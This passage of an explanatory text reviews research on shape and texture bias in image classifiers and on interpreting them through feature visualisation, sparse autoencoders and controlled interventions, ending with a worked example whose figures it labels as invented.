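Sawada and colleagues measured accuracy on six small datasets but did not use cue-conflict images, so it is unknown whether shape bias itself changed. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points for traffic signs and 0.5 points for silhouettes. It fell by 0.9 points for sketches, 1.6 for anime faces, 3.7 for textures and 12.8 for dog breeds. They attribute the large loss on dogs to the network relying less on texture. A simpler explanation is that the fixed filters now receive inputs unlike those they learned from. The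 loss on sketches supports this explanation, because a network that relied more on shape should have improved there.

Another network in the same study gives better evidence for the value of a wider reach. It was trained on ImageNet with spread-out convolution filters, so the filters had adapted to their wider spacing. It gained 3.1 points on sketches, 2.1 on silhouettes and 4.3 on anime faces, but lost 26.5 on dog breeds.

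Language can enter training without any pictures with captions. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, compared two ways of using a language model whose weights stay fixed. In explicit guidance, the model turns a short description of each class into a list of numbers, and the image network learns to reproduce the similarities between these lists:

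$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\frac{\lambda}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(S^{\text{image}}_{ij}-S^{\text{text}}_{ij}\big)^2$$

$S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features of items $i$ and $j$ among the $N$ images in a batch, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term. If the descriptions of "wolf" and "dog" are similar and those of "wolf" and "truck" are not, the loss pushes the image features towards the same pattern of similarities. With ordinary labels, all wrong classes count as equally wrong. In implicit guidance, part of the language model is between the image network and the final classifier.

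Networks trained with either method gave more shape answers on cue-conflict images than ordinarily trained networks did. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, explicit guidance raised accuracy from 58.7% to 65.6%, and the same networks' accuracy on artistic pictures of objects rose from 10.6% to 15.0%. In a test where the background usually indicates the type of bird, accuracy on waterbirds shown on land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with explicit guidance and to 20.2% with implicit guidance, so the networks still misclassified most of these images. Implicit guidance also reduced ordinary accuracy on two of three datasets and helped only against the stronger adversarial attacks. Gowda and colleagues did not test arrangement directly, so the added shape answers could come from local contours.

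### Is the bias a property of the architecture?

Lu and colleagues' results add to the evidence that the CNN architecture doesn't make texture bias inevitable, at least as measured with cue-conflict images. Replacing the CNN with a transformer doesn't solve the problem by itself. On the anagrams, the transformer trained on class labels did only slightly better than ResNet-50, while SigLIP's transformer, of the same type and size, did far better after training on images with text. Language isn't essential, since DINOv2 also did well after training without text or labels.

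Architecture still sets limits that training cannot remove. A BagNet cannot use the arrangement of distant parts, whatever its training. Aliasing depends on stride and pooling. Feather and colleagues found no form of training that made metamers from late layers as recognisable to people as photographs. These limits are part of the perceptual topology even if that term covers only architecture.

All the highest-scoring networks on the anagrams are transformers, so the results leave open whether high scores depend on that architecture. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets each patch of the image draw on any other patch, however distant, within a single layer. When Doshi and colleagues restricted each patch of DINOv2 to neighbours one or two patches away, its score dropped sharply, especially when they did so in the middle layers. Restricting each patch to more distant ones made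 hardly any difference. Long-range connections therefore matter for how DINOv2 solves the task, but a deep CNN can also combine distant parts of an image, though it needs more layers to do so.

The amount of data alone doesn't explain the transformers' lead, since the 86 networks included CNNs trained on about a billion images. The fairest comparison would train a CNN on the same images and text as SigLIP, with the same objective, and test both on the anagrams. Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison in their test of abstract shapes, using the CNN and transformer versions of CLIP. The CNN named the hidden shape in 16.7% of cases and the transformer in 15.5%.

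## Using feature visualisations to interpret a classifier

Tests of texture, shape and arrangement measure a network's general tendencies. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular classifier usually has a narrower question, such as whether it recognises an object partly by something else that often appears in the same photographs. Offert and Bell approach such questions by using feature visualisation to look for oddities in a dataset.

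### Fences, sunglasses and dumbbells

Offert and Bell visualised class outputs of InceptionV3 and selected by hand some that showed unexpected things about ImageNet. The image for "fence" showed the regular geometry of a fence and what looked like people behind it. They then looked through the 1,300 training photographs for the class and found a few of people confined behind fences.

A visualisation doesn't show how often a cue occurs in the photographs. A rare cue can be prominent because the search adds whatever raises the class score, and even an uncommon cue can be strong evidence for the class. Suppose 65 of the 1,300 fence photographs (5%) show people behind wire mesh, compared with 0.05% of the photographs in other classes. The pattern is then 100 times as common in fence photographs as in the others, so giving it weight would lower the training loss.

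Offert and Bell conclude that people behind a fence make a photograph more fence-like to the classifier. The visualisation suggests this, and the photographs show that the classifier could have learned it, but testing it directly would require comparing the classifier's scores for the same fence with and without a person. They also ran a photograph from the class through Google's reverse image search, which returned the Wikipedia entry on chain-link fencing even though the person in the photograph was more prominent than the fence. They consider a connection with ImageNet likely but unverifiable. The search result is weak evidence for that connection, since the photograph does contain a fence and a search engine could match it without ImageNet.

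The image for "sunglass" mixed glasses with parts of the body, and the lenses seemed to reflect desert landscapes. The training photographs confirmed the reflections, because many are close-ups that show the surroundings or the photographer in the lenses. However, Offert and Bell acknowledge that the desert was their own reading.

"The lenses reflect a landscape" and "the landscape is a desert" are separate claims, and the photographs supported only the first. A viewer who correctly recognises one thing in an ambiguous picture easily adds a detail from experience, which then seems as well supported as the rest. It therefore helps to write down each part of an interpretation before looking at the photographs, then check each part separately. Offert and Bell chose their examples for being surprising, so the examples show that visualisation can reveal a peculiarity of the data, but not how many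 peculiarities it misses.

In an older example, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) shows visualisations of dumbbells with a weightlifter's arm attached. The method's constraint only made the image's statistics more like those of photographs, for example by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated. That is unlikely to produce an arm, so the arm probably came from the classifier. Mordvintsev and colleagues guess that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but they do not report checking them.

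Even if they are right about the photographs, the visualisation doesn't show how much the classifier depends on the arm. The dumbbell and the arm probably both raise the class score, as do the fur and the dog's head in a visualisation that contains both. Testing the classifier on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor would show whether it also needs the arm.

### Units that respond to several things

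Unlike a class output, a unit in a middle layer has no name, and its visualisation may suggest one that covers only part of what it responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, the results for unit 55 in mixed4e included cats, foxes and car bodies when the search used a diversity term. The unit is *polysemantic*, because cats and car bodies have no obvious description in common. A unit with diverse results can still be easy to interpret, such as unit 9 in mixed5a, which responds to several kinds of ball that look different but are easy to describe together.

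Unit 55 can respond to an animal's face or a car, so an activation of 3 doesn't show which one caused it. If researchers remove the unit and the network makes more mistakes with cats, they can't conclude that the unit is a cat detector, since mistakes with cars may increase too.

Offert and Bell call this mismatch between units and human concepts *semantic bias*, and distinguish it from the *syntactic bias* they see in the noise of unconstrained visualisations. They think a CNN can classify coherent objects partly because it spreads each one over many shared units. They also distinguish semantic bias from a more ordinary ambiguity, which arises because a class contains objects that look different or appear from different angles.

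Offert and Bell's account is convincing for single units, but a combination of units could still match a human concept. They allow for this, though they say that finding such combinations generally requires a lot of supervision or additional inductive biases.

### Looking for directions instead of units

At one position in the image, the activations of a layer's units form a list of numbers. A combination of units is a *direction* in the space of such lists, and researchers can visualise it by maximising a weighted sum of the units' activations. For example, in *Feature Visualization*, adding a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often gave interpretable images too, but less often than single units did. In 2017, the researchers had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

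The choice matters because a single unit can respond to more than one feature. Suppose a layer has only two units but represents three features: cats by the direction (1, 0), boats by (0, 1) and cars by (0.6, 0.8). The first unit then responds to cats and cars, and the second to boats and cars. Representing more features than there are units is called *superposition*, and it is a leading hypothesis for why polysemantic units exist.

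A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to recover such directions without being told what they mean. It approximates each list of activations $x$ as a constant $b$ plus a sum of learned directions $d_i$, which researchers also call features:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and there are usually more features than units. Training lowers the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the strengths:

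$$L=\Big\|x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

In this version, the strengths are never negative and every direction has length 1. The penalty favours descriptions that use few features. If the two units have activations (3, 4) and $b$ is zero, a car feature of strength 5 reproduces them, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). A cat feature of strength 3 and a boat feature of strength 4 also reproduce them. The strengths add up to 5 in the first description and 7 in the second, so the penalty favours the first.

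If the photograph shows a cat on a boat, this description is wrong. Sparsity is an assumption about how the network represents features. Like the constraints on a visualisation, it makes the result easier to read but may also create some of the order people find in it.

### What sparse autoencoders found in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with strong activations because most positions contain background. Gorton then interpreted each feature by visualising it and looking at photographs whose activations fell in each of ten equal intervals between zero and the feature's highest activation.

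Some units that had been hard to interpret separated into simpler features. The Circuits researchers had been unable to categorise unit 44 of conv2d1, but the autoencoder decomposed it into a mixture of features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabors. A unit in mixed3b that responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

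The curve detectors provide a stricter test because researchers already knew so much about them. Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched known curve units. Others responded to drawn curves at angles for which no single unit existed. Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and one feature that still responded to both curves.

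Gorton suspected that this last feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty $\lambda$. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger. This result supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey, so it doesn't establish what share of polysemantic units can be separated this way.

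A later analysis questions whether the extra curve detectors were missing at all. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group directions into blocks, so that a feature can vary continuously along several dimensions. They conclude that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from one continuous representation of curves. In a simplified version, the network represents a curve at angle $\theta$ by the pair $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, and a detector that prefers the angle $\varphi$ outputs

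$$a=\max\big(0,\;\cos(\theta-\varphi)\big)$$

For a curve at 30 degrees, detectors at 0 and 90 degrees output 0.87 and 0.50. A detector at 45 degrees would output 0.97 but add no information, because the first two outputs already determine the angle. On this view, the number of curve detectors depends partly on how finely one divides the circle. The representation in InceptionV1 is more complicated and includes additional waves that repeat more often around the circle.

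Fel and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data with known features. It recovered 93% to 97% of each feature's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. However, they built the data as sums of mostly curved, multi-dimensional shapes, which is the structure their method assumes. The test shows that an ordinary autoencoder can break up a continuous feature, but not how often this happens in a classifier.

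### Changing a feature and watching the label

A feature can be easy to recognise and still have little effect on the classification. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites Stevens and others for the principle that interpreting a feature requires controlled interventions as well as examples that strongly activate it.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, did this for a ResNet-18 fine-tuned to recognise ten classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. A sparse autoencoder described the 512 averaged activations just before the class scores. Activation maximisation of one feature gave round objects with the surface of a golf ball, and maps of real photographs showed which regions activated the features. Flovik then weakened chosen features by changing the last layer's weights:

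$$w'_{ij}=w_{ij}\,\max\big(0,\;1-\alpha\,|c_j|\big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ connects channel $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the channel's share in the chosen direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When Flovik suppressed the dominant "church" feature, accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, while accuracy on the other classes changed little.

This shows that the edit removed something the network needed to recognise churches, but it may also have removed other features, because the formula weakens whole channels and everything they represent. In the two-unit example, suppressing the car direction (0.6, 0.8) with $\alpha=1.25$ reduces the first unit's weights to a quarter of their original values and the second's to zero, so the network also loses three quarters of its evidence for cats. Flovik obtained much the same result for churches with ROME, an editing method that doesn't use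 the autoencoder's features, so disabling a class is not strong evidence on its own that someone has interpreted it correctly.

Both churches and column-shaped petrol pumps activated a "tower" feature. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, perhaps because churches have other recognisable features such as steeples and stained glass. It also slightly increased accuracy on chain saws. Visualisation alone could not have shown the difference between churches and petrol pumps or the effect on chain saws.

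Flovik also found that accuracy stays stable as suppression increases and then drops sharply. The class score falls throughout, but the predicted label changes only when another class scores higher. A weak intervention can therefore leave accuracy unchanged even though the network relies on the feature.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to every layer of three vision transformers. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field judged the resulting features easier to interpret than single units. The researchers labelled 6,600 features by hand and found curve detectors that together covered all angles, so such detectors are not limited to CNNs.

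They also traced which features led to a classification. For "freight car", these included wheels, a container and graffiti, which often covers freight cars in ImageNet. They then removed features like graffiti from the network for several classes with known misleading cues. To measure the effect, they paired photographs of each class with photographs that contain only the misleading cue. On average, the real member of the class got the higher score in 85.4% of pairs before the removal and 90.4% after it, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. This is direct evidence that the removed features had misled the classifier. But earlier work had already identified the classes and their cues, so finding an unsuspected cue would probably be harder.

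### Difficulties that remain

Researchers still have to work out what each learned direction means, usually with the same visualisations and photographs as before. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found the visualisations for layers mixed4a to mixed4e very abstract. They usually agreed with the photographs that activated the feature, but were hard to interpret without those photographs. The experiments on how well people read visualisations used units as targets, and switching to directions doesn't remove the problems those experiments revealed.

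The autoencoder adds its own problems. Some features never become active, though Bozoukov reduced their number by keeping only the 32 strongest features at each position instead of using a penalty. In Flovik's study, repeated training runs produced different sets of features, but suppressing the dominant feature had consistent effects. The study of vision transformers found many middle-layer features hard to describe and acknowledges that its labels are partly subjective.

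A good accuracy score doesn't prove that a direction has the right label either. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) started with a named concept, such as "horse", and trained a simple classifier on the activations of a ResNet-50 to separate 50 photographs that contained a horse from 50 that didn't. They then trained a second classifier whose "horse" examples were photographs without horses that the first had wrongly accepted. Across 148 concepts, the second kind of classifier correctly sorted 74% of new photographs, although it had never been trained on an example of the concept. The first kind sorted 81% correctly, and chance was 50%.

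Feature visualisation helped to expose the problem, as the image for the "car" direction contained roads and vegetation, and so did the image for the direction trained without cars. But it can also miss such cues. For "building", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used maps of individual photographs to find a response in the upper corners, possibly to sky, that other visualisation methods did not easily reveal.

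### Following one suspected cue

The fence case is a good example of how to combine these methods because Offert and Bell's account leaves the last tests to be done. Suppose we suspect that InceptionV3 treats people behind wire mesh as evidence for "fence". The results below are invented to show what each step could establish.

We begin by visualising the class output from several random starts and under several constraints. If human figures appear behind the mesh in most of the images, it is worth testing whether the classifier relies on them. The images can't establish that the figures affect how it classifies photographs, or even that they are people. The classifier may still use this cue if no figures appear, since a visualisation can miss it.

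Next, we run the network on photographs from all classes, sort them by their "fence" score and look at examples from the whole range. Suppose 20% of the fence photographs in the top tenth show people behind mesh, compared with 5% of all fence photographs. This cue is then associated with a high score, but the people may not be what raises it. Photographers may stand closer to the fence when someone is behind it, which makes the mesh larger and clearer. We also look at high-scoring photographs from other classes. If many show people behind a goal net, for example, the mesh, the people or both could be raising the score.

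To separate these possibilities, we make test images that vary only the cue. We take photographs of empty fences and make two versions of each, one with a person behind the mesh and one with a barrel of the same size as a control. Suppose the average "fence" score is 12.0 for the empty fence, 12.2 with the barrel and 13.5 with the person. The person raises the score by 1.3 more than the barrel does. If all other class scores were the same in both versions, the odds of "fence" against any other class would be $e^{1.3} \approx 3.7$ times as high with the person as with the barrel. In practice, a person may also raise the scores of clothing classes, so we should record the probabilities too. Adding the same person to photographs without a fence would show whether the mesh is necessary for the effect.

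Such a result would show that adding a person raises the score in these images, but not how often this changes a label. Part of the effect could also come from traces of the editing. Using several people, barrels and editing methods would reduce that risk.

Finally, we remove the cue from real photographs and measure the change in accuracy. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so if 5% of them contained the cue, we would have two or three to test. Suppose we instead collect 200 new photographs of people behind fences, and the network classifies 80% of them correctly. Accuracy falls to 70% when we paint out the people, and to 78% when we repaint an equally large area of background. The difference between these two accuracies, 8 points or 16 photographs, is our estimate of how much the network relies on the people in these photographs.

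The average loss over all fence photographs would be only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points, which is easy to overlook. A classifier can therefore rely strongly on a rare cue even if its overall accuracy changes little. Even if accuracy did not fall at all, the people might still have contributed to the score, because the mesh could be enough to keep the label the same, just as churches remained recognisable without the tower feature.

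These steps don't show where in the network the cue has its effect. To find out, we could train a sparse autoencoder, look for a feature that responds to people behind mesh, and repeat the test images with that feature suppressed. If images with the person no longer score higher than images with the barrel, but the scores for empty fences stay the same, the effect probably depends on that feature. If the scores for empty fences also fall, suppressing the feature has removed evidence of the fence itself as well.
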